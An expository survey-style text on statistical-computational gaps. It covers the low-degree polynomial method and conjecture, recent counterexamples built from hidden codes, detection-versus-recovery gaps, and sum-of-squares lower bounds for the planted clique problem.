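The bound on the degree can't be raised much if brute-force search works as expected. A clique of about 2 log₂ n vertices has about 2(log₂ n)² edges, so a polynomial for detecting such cliques has degree of order (log n)². In 2025 Wein noted that nobody had written out a proof that polynomials of this degree succeed. Many other planted problems seem to need degree n^c for some constant c > 0 in their hard range, which makes planted clique one of the easiest hard problems.

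The advantage can make a problem look easier than it is, because a rare event under the planted distribution can inflate E_P f without helping a test. In the planted dense subgraph problem, for example, the advantage is unbounded in part of the range that researchers believe to be hard. Researchers handle this by computing the advantage only for planted instances in which the rare event doesn't happen. A bound for those instances also rules out strong separation in the original problem.

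A bounded advantage also doesn't rule out every test that compares a low-degree polynomial with a cutoff. Occasional huge values could make a polynomial's standard deviation very large even if the polynomial falls on the correct side of the cutoff almost every time. Wein knows of no natural problem where this makes a difference, but calls ruling out such tests an important open question. *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs* (2026) studies these tests for a detection problem on graphs in which every vertex has the same number of neighbours.

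### The low-degree conjecture

Everything so far is a theorem about polynomials. To say something about all fast algorithms, researchers rely on a conjecture that Samuel Hopkins stated in his 2018 thesis. For graphs it goes as follows. Suppose that

- the null distribution is G(n, 1/2);
- relabelling the vertices does not change the planted distribution;
- Adv(D) stays bounded for some D of at least (log n)^(1+c), where c > 0 is a constant.

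A noisy version of the planted graph replaces each edge or non-edge, with some fixed probability, by a fresh coin flip. Under the conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can detect the planting in this noisy graph with error rates that tend to 0.

The degree is slightly above log n to leave a margin beyond what eigenvalue methods need. The noise excludes fragile algebraic methods. Gaussian elimination, for example, solves systems of parity equations where low-degree polynomials fail, but it breaks down when a small fraction of the equations are wrong. The symmetry condition excludes planted distributions built from certain error-correcting codes, whose decoders depend on the order of the positions.

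The conjecture doesn't cover planted clique as the previous section defined it, because the noise would remove some of the clique's edges. Even if the conjecture were true, it would only show that a clique with some edges missing is hard to detect.

Songtao Mao disproved this form of the conjecture in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026), as the next section explains. Researchers still use it as a rule of thumb. *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs* describes it as a heuristic that should apply to many natural problems, although nobody has precisely described which ones.

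If polynomials of higher degree also fail, researchers take this as evidence that a problem needs more time. The usual rule is that degree D corresponds to a running time of about n^D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. If all polynomials of degree n^0.5 fail, the rule predicts a running time of roughly e^(n^0.5). For planted clique, degree (log n)² corresponds roughly to the quasi-polynomial time of brute-force search. The rule also matches the best known algorithms for versions of sparse and tensor principal component analysis, where the running time rises smoothly as the signal weakens. But the evidence for the rule is weaker for running times slower than polynomial. Wein knew of no proof that polynomials of degree well above log n succeed where the slower algorithms do, so part of the match is assumed.

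### From detection to recovery

The advantage measures how well low-degree polynomials can detect a planted structure. For recovery, Schramm and Wein (2020), in *Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials*, use the smallest average squared error that any polynomial of degree at most D can achieve when estimating a single hidden number, such as x, which is 1 if vertex 1 is in the clique and 0 otherwise. Always answering k/n gives an error of (k/n)(1 − k/n). Recovery is hard for low-degree polynomials if none of them does noticeably better than this.

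For planted clique, this threshold is also √n. When k = n^a with a < 1/2, polynomials up to the same degree as before hardly improve on the constant guess. When a > 1/2, a constant-degree polynomial has an error below any chosen power 1/n^c, small enough to identify the whole clique.

These bounds are harder to prove because the error depends on how the polynomial behaves on planted data. The entries of a planted graph are not independent, so the χ_α are no longer perpendicular, and the exact formula involves inverting a matrix with one row for every pattern. Hopkins and Steurer had proposed measuring the polynomial's size under the null instead. Schramm and Wein showed that this gives the wrong answer when detection is easier than recovery, because a polynomial can score well just by being much larger on planted data. For data made up of a signal plus independent noise, they first average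 the polynomial over the signal. This can't increase its mean square (by Jensen's inequality), and it leaves a polynomial in the noise alone, for which perpendicular axes are available again.

Their main example is the planted submatrix problem. It starts with a symmetric n × n matrix of Gaussian noise with variance 1. The planting puts each index in a hidden set with probability ρ, then adds λ to every entry whose row and column are both in the set. Take n = 1,000,000, ρ = n^(−1/4) and λ = 0.01. The hidden set has about 31,600 members, so the planting adds about 10⁷ to the sum of all entries. The standard deviation of that sum is about 1.4 × 10⁶, so the shift is about seven standard deviations, which is easy to detect.

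Finding the hidden set is harder. Row sums don't identify its members, because a member's row sum is only about 316 above average, with a standard deviation of 1,000, and there are a million rows. The leading eigenvector doesn't help either, since the planted block has an eigenvalue of about 316 and the noise has eigenvalues up to 2,000.

Let λ = n^(−a) and ρ = n^(−b), with b < 1/2. Adding up the entries detects the planting when a < 1 − 2b, but the known polynomial-time recovery algorithms need a < 1/2 − b. Schramm and Wein proved that low-degree polynomials have the same recovery threshold. If a > 1/2 − b, there is a constant ε > 0 such that no polynomial of degree up to n^ε does noticeably better than a constant guess. If a < 1/2 − b, polynomials of constant degree give almost perfect estimates. They describe their results as the first to show low-degree hardness of recovery where detection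 is easy.

The gap shrinks but doesn't close when the null distribution has the same mean and covariance as the planted distribution. Schramm and Wein checked this null because one with even a slightly higher mean than the original would defeat the test that adds up the entries. Detection remained easy for a < (4/3)(1/2 − b). In the example, where b = 1/4, the range in which detection is easy and recovery apparently hard shrinks from 1/4 < a < 1/2 to 1/4 < a < 1/3.

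### Explaining detection-recovery gaps

*Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (Li, 2026) argues for such gaps more simply, using only the detection advantage. A recovery algorithm would give a detection test with an extremely low false alarm rate, and even a large advantage may be too small to allow such a test.

We first create two matrices with the same signal but independent noise by adding fresh Gaussian noise to one copy of the original matrix and subtracting a suitable multiple of that noise from another. We then run the recovery algorithm on one matrix and check whether its estimate also fits the other. If there is a planted signal, the fit is good with at least constant probability. If there is only noise, the estimate is independent of the other matrix, so the probability of a good fit is about e^(−C(λρn)²) for some constant C > 0. In the example above, (λρn)² is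 100,000.

Suppose we have a large collection of M matrices that are either all pure noise or include one planted matrix at a random position. If M is much smaller than 1 over the false alarm rate, we can run the test on every matrix and expect no false alarms, while still detecting the planted matrix with constant probability. But the likelihood ratio for the collection is the average of M individual likelihood ratios, so the squared advantage is M times smaller than for a single matrix. If M is much larger than the original squared advantage, the new advantage tends to 0, and under the low-degree heuristic no fast test can do noticeably better than guessing. A fast recovery algorithm would contradict this whenever some M is much larger than the original squared advantage but much smaller than 1 over the false alarm rate.

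For the planted submatrix problem, Li concludes that recovery with a > 1/2 − b takes time at least e^(n^(2a − o(1))), which matches the running time of the best known algorithms where recovery is statistically possible. The same approach reproduces known recovery bounds for planted dense subgraphs and community detection. It also gives new evidence of hardness for several synchronisation problems, which involve estimating unknown rotations from noisy comparisons between them.

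Schramm and Wein's bound is a theorem about polynomials, whereas Li's conclusion covers all algorithms but depends on the heuristic. Li also uses the heuristic in a demanding setting, because for planted submatrix the collection contains exponentially many matrices and the problem lacks the full symmetry that Hopkins required. Li acknowledges both points and presents the results as conditional evidence.

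### The record of predictions

Since the general conjecture is false, the case for the method rests largely on its record. Wein's survey lists several dozen models in which the degree that polynomials need is consistent with the running time of the best known algorithms. They include

- graphs: planted cliques and dense subgraphs, community detection, and matching the vertices of two correlated graphs;
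- matrices and tensors: sparse principal component analysis, planted submatrices, and tensor principal component analysis;
- other planted data: sparse linear regression, group testing and mixtures of Gaussians;
- optimisation with nothing planted: large independent sets in sparse graphs, random k-SAT, and spin glasses (models of disordered magnets).

In community detection, low-degree polynomials reproduce even the exact constant in the conjectured computational threshold, the Kesten–Stigum threshold. For two equal communities, this is the condition (a − b)² > 2(a + b) from the first section. There is no gap in that case, but one appears below the threshold when there are enough communities.

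The list is weaker evidence than its length suggests. It compares low-degree polynomials with the best known algorithms, so a new algorithm could show that a prediction now counted as correct is wrong. It also leaves out problems where a fast algorithm provably beats low-degree polynomials, which Wein discusses separately. For some entries, there is a proof that polynomials fail in the hard range but no matching proof that they succeed in the easy range.

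More recent work adds cases where the method correctly predicts no gap. Choi, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems*, put a Gaussian measurement on every pair of m vertices and raised the mean by μ on the edges of a hidden structure. For stars, perfect matchings, spanning trees, paths and cycles, the low-degree bound agrees with both the statistical threshold and a polynomial-time test, up to factors smaller than any power of m. For a hidden clique of k vertices, the statistical threshold for μ is about the smaller of 1/√k and m/k², while the low-degree threshold is about the smaller of 1 and m/k². With m = 10,000 and k = 200, these are roughly 0.07 and 0.25, and the best polynomial-time tests considered in the paper need μ to be about 0.25.

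## Counterexamples to the low-degree conjecture

Besides a bounded advantage, Hopkins's conjecture requires a purely random null distribution, symmetry under relabelling, and noise. Until 2026, every known polynomial-time algorithm that beat low-degree polynomials did so on problems that violated at least one of these three conditions. In July 2026, Songtao Mao found an algorithm that beats them on a problem that meets all three.

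### Exact algebra without noise

Suppose each of m equations specifies the parity of three of n unknown bits. Under the planted distribution, a hidden assignment determines the right-hand sides, and under the null they are coin flips. Once m is well above n, Gaussian elimination distinguishes the two, because a null system almost never has a solution. Low-degree polynomials fail until m reaches about n^(3/2). For n = 10,000, that is about a million equations, while elimination needs only somewhat more than 10,000.

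Low-degree polynomials fail here because the right-hand sides of a group of equations are independent coin flips unless some of the left-hand sides add up to zero modulo 2. When the number of equations is well below n^(3/2), a random system almost never contains a small group that cancels this way. Gaussian elimination finds cancellations that involve many equations at once.

Lattice reduction, a method for finding short vectors in a regular grid of points, also solves some problems predicted to be hard. Wein gives the example of finding a vector of +1s and −1s hidden in a random d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space. Low-degree algorithms work only when d is well below √n, but the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm works for every d up to n − 1.

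A little noise makes both Gaussian elimination and lattice reduction fail, and researchers believe that the noisy parity problem is hard below n^(3/2). Wein argues that the low-degree threshold still describes what robust algorithms can do, but he treats these examples as a warning about noiseless problems such as planted clique.

### Codes and symmetry

Some algebraic methods tolerate noise by design. An error-correcting code is a set of strings, called codewords, that differ in so many places that a decoder can recover a codeword after some of its symbols change. *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture* (Holmgren and Wein, 2020) uses a random codeword as the planted string and a uniformly random string as the null. In one code from the family it uses, with length n = 2,688, any 89 bits of a random codeword are independent and uniformly random, yet a fast decoder can correct 44 wrong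 bits. Both numbers grow in proportion to n, so the low-degree advantage is zero up to a degree proportional to n. The test runs the decoder and checks whether the string is close to a codeword, which a random string almost never is.

The decoder needs each bit's position, so this example violates the symmetry condition. Holmgren and Wein also found a counterexample that satisfies the condition, using real-valued data. A single real number has enough digits to store both a symbol and its position in the codeword, so decoding still works after the numbers are shuffled. Hopkins's noise replaces a few entries and leaves the rest intact, which a decoder can handle. Holmgren and Wein proposed changing every real entry slightly instead, which excludes their example.

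The conjecture holds for planted distributions on n-bit strings that stay the same under every reordering of the bits. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (Hsieh, Kane and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the squared advantage is at most δ up to a degree of order (log n)/ε, then after noise at rate ε, the total variation distance from the null is at most a constant times (δ + 1/√n)/ε². With this symmetry, only the number of ones can carry information, and low-degree polynomials capture whatever part of that information survives the noise. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) also proves a version of this result. However, this setting has no statistical-computational gap, because no test can succeed where the polynomials fail.

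Graphs have much less symmetry than strings. Ten vertices have about 3.6 million relabelings, while their 45 pairs have about 10^56 reorderings, so a graph can keep a lot of structure when we shuffle its vertices. For symmetric matrices with Gaussian entries, Hsieh and colleagues proved the weaker result that, if the advantage is small enough, the signed count of any fixed connected pattern has nearly the same distribution under the null and the noisy planted model. A small advantage by itself only shows that the average counts are close. To cover eigenvalue methods, the result would have to extend to patterns with about log n vertices. Hsieh and colleagues believe the full statement they proved for strings is probably false for matrices.

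### A code that survives relabelling

Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, hid a code in a graph so that it survives relabelling the vertices. Their planted distribution starts with a random polynomial p with d coefficients over a finite field with q elements, where q is a power of two slightly above n. Half of the vertices each receive a random field element a and the value p(a), written together as a string of 2 log₂ q bits. These bits determine which of 2 log₂ q special vertices the vertex is joined to (there are 40 special vertices when n is a million). Every other pair is joined with probability 1/2, and the vertices are randomly relabelled to hide the special ones.

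Any d − 1 values of a random polynomial with d coefficients are independent and uniform, so any d − 1 pairs in the graph are distributed like independent coin flips. The construction allows d up to n^(1−6ε), where ε is the noise rate, so the advantage is exactly zero up to a degree not far below n.

The test tries every ordered choice of special vertices. For each choice, it reads the points (a, p(a)) and runs a list decoder, which finds every polynomial of degree at most d that passes through more than √(nd) of the n points. A point survives the noise only if all its bits do. With 40 bits and 5% noise, about 13% of the points survive. This fraction falls as n grows, but slowly enough for the decoder to succeed.

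Trying all the choices takes quasi-polynomial time, n^(O(log n)). By the usual rule, if polynomials of degree this close to n fail, the problem should take nearly exponential time, so the rule is false even with noise and relabelling symmetry. This does not refute the polynomial-time version of the conjecture. Buhai and colleagues found a polynomial-time test for three-dimensional arrays with two sides so short that a computer can try every ordering of them, but these arrays don't have the symmetry that Hopkins required.

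### A polynomial-time counterexample

The slow part of that test is the search for the special vertices. In Mao's construction, every vertex carries the same kind of hidden information, so a test can start from any of them.

All the arithmetic is modulo 2. Each vertex i has a hidden point x_i, a string of order log n bits. Mao fixes K polynomials f₁, …, f_K in these bits, each of degree at most r, where r is a constant of at least 3 and K is of order (log n)^r. Listing the values of such a polynomial at every possible point gives a codeword of a Reed–Muller code. Vertex i gets the vector v_i = (f₁(x_i), …, f_K(x_i)). The maker then flips a coin B_ab for each pair of positions a < b, joins vertices i and j exactly when

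Σ B_ab · (v_i(a) v_j(b) + v_i(b) v_j(a)) = 1 (mod 2), summed over all a < b,

and shuffles the vertex labels.

To make small sets of edges look random, Mao chooses the polynomials and points so that no group of L or fewer vectors sums to zero, where L is of order (log n)^(r−1). He starts with polynomials for which every nonzero sum takes the values 0 and 1 almost equally often. If the points are random, any given sum of at most L vectors is very unlikely to vanish, and a union bound shows that for some choice of points none of these sums vanish.

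Any L/2 pairs of vertices involve at most L vertices, whose vectors are linearly independent. If these were the unit vectors (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, the formula would reduce to a single coin, different for each pair. A change of coordinates turns any independent vectors into unit vectors and leaves the distribution of B unchanged. So the L/2 pairs are exactly independent coin flips, and the advantage is zero up to degree L/2. With r = 3, L/2 is of order (log n)², more than the conjecture requires.

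The graph as a whole is far from random. Its adjacency matrix has rank at most K modulo 2, while a random one has rank close to n. Without noise, computing the rank would be enough to detect the planting, but noise destroys the linear dependencies in this matrix. Mao's test therefore uses a different matrix:

1. Take T vertices as anchors, where T is of order log n, and √n other vertices.
2. For each of the other vertices, write down T bits that record which anchors it is joined to.
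3. Multiply these bits together in every combination of at most s, where s is a small multiple of log n. The products form a column with more than √n but fewer than n entries.
4. Answer "planted" if the √n columns are linearly dependent modulo 2.

Under the null distribution, the columns come from random bits, and a theorem on Reed–Muller codes shows that they are linearly independent with high probability. The products are necessary because √n columns of only T bits would be linearly dependent under the null too.

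Under the planted distribution without noise, each of the T bits for vertex j is a polynomial of degree at most r in the bits of x_j, so a product of s of these T bits has degree at most rs. Because x_j has few bits, the polynomials of degree at most rs in them form a space whose dimension is only a small power of n. The columns all lie in a space of at most this dimension, and there are more columns than dimensions, so the columns are linearly dependent.

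A column stays intact if the noise misses all T of its bits. For example, with 50 anchors and 1% noise, about 60% of the columns stay intact. In general, the intact share falls like a small negative power of n. If the noise rate is below a certain constant, the intact columns still outnumber the dimensions of their space, so they are linearly dependent. The full set of columns is then dependent too, because adding vectors to a dependent set leaves it dependent.

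The elimination takes fewer than n² steps, so the total time is O(n²), about as long as it takes to read the graph. Under the conjecture, no polynomial-time test works at any fixed noise rate, so a test that works at one rate disproves it. Mao's argument extends to higher-dimensional arrays and to Gaussian data. It does not give a polynomial-time way to find suitable points, so generating these graphs quickly requires some information prepared in advance.

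Mao worked on the proof with ChatGPT models. According to GPT 5.4's responses, his early constructions could not combine relabelling symmetry with efficient decoding. Later discussions with GPT 5.6 led to the final construction and the rank argument.

### When the null entries depend on each other

Two other counterexamples use no codes, but their null distributions do not have independent entries. Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026) give one in *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*. They draw each null sample by multiplying a vector of n independent standard Gaussians by another Gaussian number λ, which all n coordinates share. Under the planted distribution, each sample is instead the zero vector with probability α. They take α = n^(−c) for a constant c > 0 and draw m = n^c · ln n samples. With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, about nine of the 921 planted samples are zero, so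 a test can distinguish the two distributions by checking for zero vectors.

To see why polynomials miss this, let f be a polynomial of degree k in one sample, shifted so that f(0) = 0. Planting changes the average of f by α times its null average, which Jia and Vijayaraghavan prove is at most of order √k standard deviations. One sample therefore adds at most order α²k to the squared advantage, and m samples add about mα²k = k · ln n/n^c, which stays bounded for k up to about n^c/ln n.

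The bound holds because of the random scale λ. For an ordinary Gaussian vector with n = 10,000, the squared length is about 10,000 with a standard deviation of 141, so a zero vector is 71 standard deviations below the average and a quadratic polynomial detects it easily. With the random scale, the standard deviation rises to about 14,000, which puts zero less than one standard deviation from the average. The planted samples can be distinguished only because several of them are in the same tiny region, where null samples almost never fall. A version of the test still works when an adversary moves every sample slightly.

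The other example, from Buhai and colleagues, uses random matrices with all eigenvalues between −1 and 0 under the null, while a planted matrix also has one slightly positive eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue distinguishes the two cases, even after noise is added, but the advantage tends to 0 for degrees up to about n^(1/3). In the previous section, the polynomial that imitated an eigenvalue test needed a power of only 98 because the planted eigenvalue was 1.1. For a planted eigenvalue of 1.001, it would need a power of about 9,200.

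Neither example contradicts Hopkins's conjecture, which assumes independent null entries. The examples still matter in practice because researchers often apply the low-degree method to problems where the null entries are dependent.

### What counts as a natural problem

Noise, symmetry and a bounded advantage therefore don't imply hardness. But the counterexamples haven't changed any threshold for planted clique. In September 2026, two months after the polynomial-time counterexample, Kunisky and Cheng Mao still listed low-degree bounds among the evidence that smaller cliques are hard to find. Li, writing after the 2025 counterexample, calls the framework highly valuable for predicting hardness. One argument for this view is that every counterexample that meets all of Hopkins's conditions contains a hidden algebraic code, and nobody has found such a code in planted clique or community detection.

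However, this defence covers only "natural" problems, and nobody has defined the word. Holmgren and Wein explained it by listing examples. Wein writes that a precise description has proven difficult, partly because it takes years to find out whether a proposed description holds up. Jia and Vijayaraghavan call their own problem natural because it is a special case of finding a low-dimensional subspace that contains a fraction of the data.

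How much these counterexamples matter depends on the problem. For planted clique, Buhai and colleagues suggest that decades of failed attempts to find a better algorithm may be as strong as any other evidence of hardness. For a new problem, such as one from cryptography, the low-degree bound may be nearly all the evidence there is, and they advise significant caution. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (Błasiok, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for that caution. It refutes conjectures that noisy parity equations are hard whenever the pattern of variables in the equations is spread out enough, by building well-spread patterns for which decoding a Reed–Muller code solves the problem in polynomial time.

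Songtao Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude low-dimensional algebraic structure that remains efficiently detectable after noise. He notes that attacks on some variants of the McEliece cryptosystem, an encryption scheme based on codes, also multiply codewords and check whether the products span an unusually small space. A conjecture that excluded every structure a fast algorithm can detect would be circular and have almost no content, so the condition has to describe the structure without referring to algorithms. Mao leaves finding a natural condition of this kind as an open problem.

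Buhai and colleagues doubt that any single tractable heuristic can capture all efficient algorithms. They propose to prove which classes of algorithms fail when the advantage is small, and the theorems of Hsieh and colleagues are a first step.

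## What sum-of-squares proofs can and cannot rule out

The sum-of-squares hierarchy is a large class of algorithms that search for short algebraic proofs. For planted clique, they try to prove that a graph has no clique of a given size, which is the refutation task. Barak, Hopkins and colleagues (*A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem*, 2016) proved that these algorithms fail on random graphs for almost all clique sizes below √n.

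### Proofs made of squares

Sum-of-squares proofs rely on the fact that a square is never negative. *Sum-of-Squares Proofs and the Quest toward Optimal Algorithms* (Barak and Steurer, 2014) gives the example a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)², which proves that ab is at most (a² + b²)/2.

For cliques, let x_i be 1 if vertex i is in the clique and 0 otherwise. Then x_i² − x_i = 0 for every vertex, and x_i x_j = 0 for every pair without an edge. Let s be the sum of all the x_i, which is the size of the clique. A sum-of-squares proof that no clique has more than B vertices is an identity of the form

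B − s = (a sum of squares of polynomials) + (multiples of the constraints),

where a multiple is any polynomial times x_i² − x_i or times x_i x_j for a missing edge. On a real clique the multiples are zero and the squares are not negative, so s is at most B. The degree of the proof is the highest degree of any term on the right.

Krivine and Stengle showed that a proof of this kind exists whenever a system of polynomial equations has no real solution, but the proof's degree may be very high. A proof of degree d has n^(O(d)) coefficients. A semidefinite program, which optimises over symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues, can search for them in time n^(O(d)). Each increase in d gives a stronger but slower algorithm, which is why the sequence of algorithms is called a hierarchy.

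### A ring of five vertices

Suppose five vertices form a ring, and each is adjacent only to the two next to it. The largest clique has two vertices. To get a degree-2 proof, we give each vertex a unit vector in the plane so that the vectors of adjacent vertices are 144° apart. Let v be the sum of the vectors of the chosen vertices, and let e be the sum of x_i x_j over the five edges. The squared length |v|² is a sum of two squares, one for each coordinate. Up to multiples of the constraints,

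|v|² = s + 2 cos(144°) · e = s − 1.618e and s² = s + 2e.

Eliminating e gives |v|² = 0.809 · s(√5 − s), so s can't exceed √5, or about 2.236. In the required form, the proof is

√5 − s = 0.447(√5 − s)² + 0.553|v|² + multiples of the constraints.

Clique sizes are whole numbers, so this rules out a clique of three. Degree 4 gives the exact bound. The ring has no triangles, so the product of two different edge terms always includes a missing edge and vanishes. Therefore e² = e up to multiples of the constraints, and

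2 − s = (2 − s)²/3 + 2(1 − e)²/3 + multiples of the constraints.

### Averages over cliques that do not exist

To show that degree 2 can't prove a bound below √5, we use a pseudo-expectation. This is a list of numbers, one for each product of at most d variables, that imitates the averages of these products over a random clique. Write Ẽf for the value that the list gives to a polynomial f, adding up its terms. The list must satisfy three conditions:

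- Ẽ1 = 1;
- Ẽ is 0 on every multiple of a constraint of degree at most d;
- Ẽf² is at least 0 for every polynomial f of degree at most d/2.

Averages over real cliques satisfy all three conditions, but so do some lists of values that don't come from any distribution. For the ring, we can set Ẽx_i = 0.447 for each vertex, and Ẽx_i x_j = 0.276 for each edge and 0 for each missing edge. The "average clique size" Ẽs is then √5. These values satisfy the degree-2 conditions, but no random clique has these averages. A clique in the ring contains at most one edge, so the five edge probabilities can add up to at most 1, and here they add up to 1.38. At degree 4, if e is the number of edges in the clique, Ẽ(1 − e)² would have to be 1 − 1.38 = −0.38, which violates the third condition.

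A pseudo-expectation Ẽ with Ẽs = k rules out every degree-d proof of a bound below k. If we apply Ẽ to both sides of a degree-d proof of a bound B, the left side becomes B − Ẽs and the right side is at least 0, so B is at least k. Bandeira, Dmitriev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Randomstrasse101* that the converse also holds by duality, so the search for a proof succeeds if no pseudo-expectation exists.

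### Random graphs at degree 2

For a graph from the null distribution, a simple choice is Ẽx_i = k/n, with Ẽx_i x_j = 2(k/n)² for an edge and 0 for a missing edge. The factor of 2 makes up for the half of all pairs that have no edge. The covariance Ẽx_i x_j − Ẽx_i · Ẽx_j is then (k/n)² for an edge and −(k/n)² for a missing edge. The covariance matrix is therefore close to

(k/n) · I + (k/n)² · A,

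where I is the identity matrix and A is the matrix of +1s and −1s from the spectral method for planted clique. The eigenvalues of A lie roughly between −2√n and 2√n, so the covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues as long as k is below about √n/2. For n = 10,000, degree 2 thus can't rule out a clique of 50, although the largest clique in such a graph nearly always has 21 vertices.

We can also use A to prove an upper bound on clique size. Let M be any symmetric matrix with 1 on the diagonal and at every edge, and any numbers at the missing edges. For a clique of s vertices, the entries of M whose row and column are both in the clique sum to s², and this sum is at most s times the largest eigenvalue of M. So no clique is larger than that eigenvalue. Putting −1 at every missing edge makes M equal to A + I, which gives a bound of about 2√n.

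The best bound at degree 2 is called the Lovász theta function. For a random graph, mathematicians long knew only that it lies between √n and 2√n, and Bandeira and colleagues listed its exact size as an open problem in April 2026. That September, Potechin and Xu proved in *Sharp Lovász-Theta Bounds on Random Graphs* (2026) that it is (1 + o(1))√n with high probability. They set the free entries of the matrix to polynomials in the graph's edges, chosen to cancel the large eigenvalues of A.

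### Pseudo-calibration

Higher degrees are harder to analyse. Feige and Krauthgamer extended the simple list above to larger sets. If S is a clique, the product of its variables gets the value (k/n)^|S| times 2 to the number of pairs in S, and otherwise 0. They used these values to prove lower bounds for the weaker Lovász-Schrijver hierarchy. Meka, Potechin and Wigderson (2015), in *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for planted clique*, used essentially the same values to prove the first sum-of-squares bound for this problem, which covers cliques up to about n^(1/d) at degree d. Later work raised this to about n^(1/(d/2+1)), or n^(1/3) at degree 4.

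These values cannot give a stronger bound. Let G_ij = 1 for an edge and −1 for a missing edge, fix a vertex i, and let p be the ℓ-th power of the sum of G_ij x_j over all j. In a planted graph, vertex i is in the clique with probability k/n, which makes the sum about k. The average of p² is therefore at least about k^(2ℓ+1)/n. Under Feige and Krauthgamer's values, it is only of order k^ℓ, because the values do not account for how vertex i is connected to the rest of the graph. Once k^(ℓ+1) is much larger than n, the square of (C k^ℓ x_i − p) therefore gets a negative value for a suitable constant C. For n = 1,000,000, the values start to fail at degree 4 when k is of order 100, well below √n = 1,000.

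An extra correction term repaired degree 4. At degree 6, Barak and colleagues report, there were too many corrections to analyse, and they led to new failures. They instead required all the corrections at once. They asked that, for every polynomial f of low degree in both the edges and the variables,

the average of Ẽf over null graphs = the average of f over planted graphs with their real cliques.

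This condition, called pseudo-calibration, means that low-degree tests can't, on average, distinguish a null graph with an imaginary clique from a planted graph with a real one. Barak and colleagues compare the values to the beliefs of an observer with limited computing time. The planted graph determines whether vertex 17 is in the clique, but an observer who can't work this out might still assign a probability based on how many neighbours the vertex has.

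The condition essentially determines the values. Let T be a set of vertex pairs, and let χ_T be the product of G_ij over those pairs, as in the low-degree calculation. Take f to be χ_T times the product x_S of the variables in S. On the planted side, f averages to the probability that the clique contains every vertex of S and T, which is about (k/n)^|S ∪ V(T)|, where V(T) is the set of vertices in T. On the null side, the average picks out the coefficient of χ_T in Ẽx_S. So

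Ẽx_S = Σ (k/n)^|S ∪ V(T)| · χ_T, summed over all T for which S ∪ V(T) has at most τ vertices,

where τ is a cutoff somewhat larger than d.

For a single vertex, the sum starts with k/n + (k/n)² Σ_j G_ij. With n = 10,000 and k = 50, these terms total 0.005 for a vertex with an average number of neighbours and 0.0075 for one with 50 more. Other terms adjust for triangles and larger patterns. If S contains two vertices without an edge between them, the terms with and without that pair cancel, so Ẽx_S is exactly 0, as the constraints require. Keeping only the sets T that lie inside S recovers Feige and Krauthgamer's values.

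For the empty set S, the formula gives Ẽ1, which should be 1. Its variance over null graphs is the sum of (k/n)^(2|V(T)|) over all nonempty T. This is the squared low-degree advantage, with a limit on the number of vertices instead of edges. So if the advantage is small, Ẽ1 is close to 1, and dividing all the values by Ẽ1 makes it exactly 1.

The hard part is proving the condition on squares, which requires a matrix indexed by sets of up to d/2 vertices to have no negative eigenvalues. All the entries depend on the same coin flips, so standard results on random matrices don't apply. Barak and colleagues factored the matrix approximately, but the errors were too large to ignore, so they factored the errors in the same way and repeated this until what remained was small enough.

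### The bound and the range it leaves open

The result is that for some constant c, with high probability over a random graph, a degree-d pseudo-expectation with Ẽs = k exists whenever

k ≤ n^(1/2 − c√(d/log n)).

If k = n^(1/2−α) for a fixed α > 0, sum-of-squares proofs of degree up to a constant times log n cannot rule out a clique of size k in a random graph on n vertices. Sum-of-squares therefore needs time n^(Ω(log n)) to rule out such a clique, about as much as brute force.

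For a fixed degree d, the theorem covers cliques of up to √n / 2^(c√(d log₂ n)) vertices, with c adjusted for the base of the logarithm. The divisor grows more slowly than any power of n but faster than any power of log n, so the theorem does not cover a clique of √n/log n vertices. If c were 1, then at degree 4 and n = 10^12 the theorem would cover cliques of up to about 158 vertices, while √n is a million. At n = 10,000 it would cover nothing.

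Kunisky and Mao noted in September 2026 that the best known bounds still leave this range open. Potechin and Xu's result closes it at degree 2, and they describe that case as a natural prerequisite for sharp thresholds at higher degrees. One obstacle is that known estimates of these matrices' eigenvalues often lose factors of log n. According to Bandeira and colleagues, any sharper estimate would improve the sum-of-squares bounds.

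Mosievskiy and Reyzin (2026), in *Multiple Planted Structures Below √n*, proved the same sum-of-squares bound for t separate cliques of k vertices each as for a single clique, with the total size kt in place of k. Splitting the planted vertices among many cliques therefore doesn't make refutation easier for this method. This bound already follows from the single-clique theorem, because their program allows one clique to contain all kt vertices, but their pseudo-expectation gives each clique about k vertices. They conjecture that when k is much smaller than √n but kt is much larger than √n, detection becomes possible around tk² = n. For n = 1,000,000 and k = 100, that would take about 100 cliques.

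### Which algorithms the bound covers

A sum-of-squares bound also applies to weaker methods. Barak and Steurer describe the hierarchy as strengthening earlier hierarchies of linear and semidefinite programs, including Lovász and Schrijver's, so the bound for planted clique applies to those too. For constraint satisfaction problems, sum-of-squares is as powerful as any family of semidefinite programs of similar size. It also includes many spectral methods, because a bound on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix such as M above is a sum-of-squares proof.

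In *The power of sum-of-squares for detecting hidden structures* (2017), Hopkins, Raghavendra and colleagues considered problems where degree-d proofs refute null instances and a planted solution survives when fresh random values replace all but a small fraction of the data. They proved that each such problem has a matrix, with entries of degree O(d) in the data, whose largest eigenvalue averages at most 1 under the null and at least n^(10d) under the planted distribution. For these problems, computing an eigenvalue can therefore replace solving a large semidefinite program.

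Hopkins and colleagues also conjectured that an ordinary polynomial of degree O(d log n) could replace the matrix. This doesn't follow from their theorem, because a very large negative eigenvalue could prevent a low-degree polynomial from detecting the positive one. If the conjecture is true, a low-degree lower bound would imply a sum-of-squares lower bound for the same problem. For planted clique, the two bounds already share a calculation, so they are not independent evidence.

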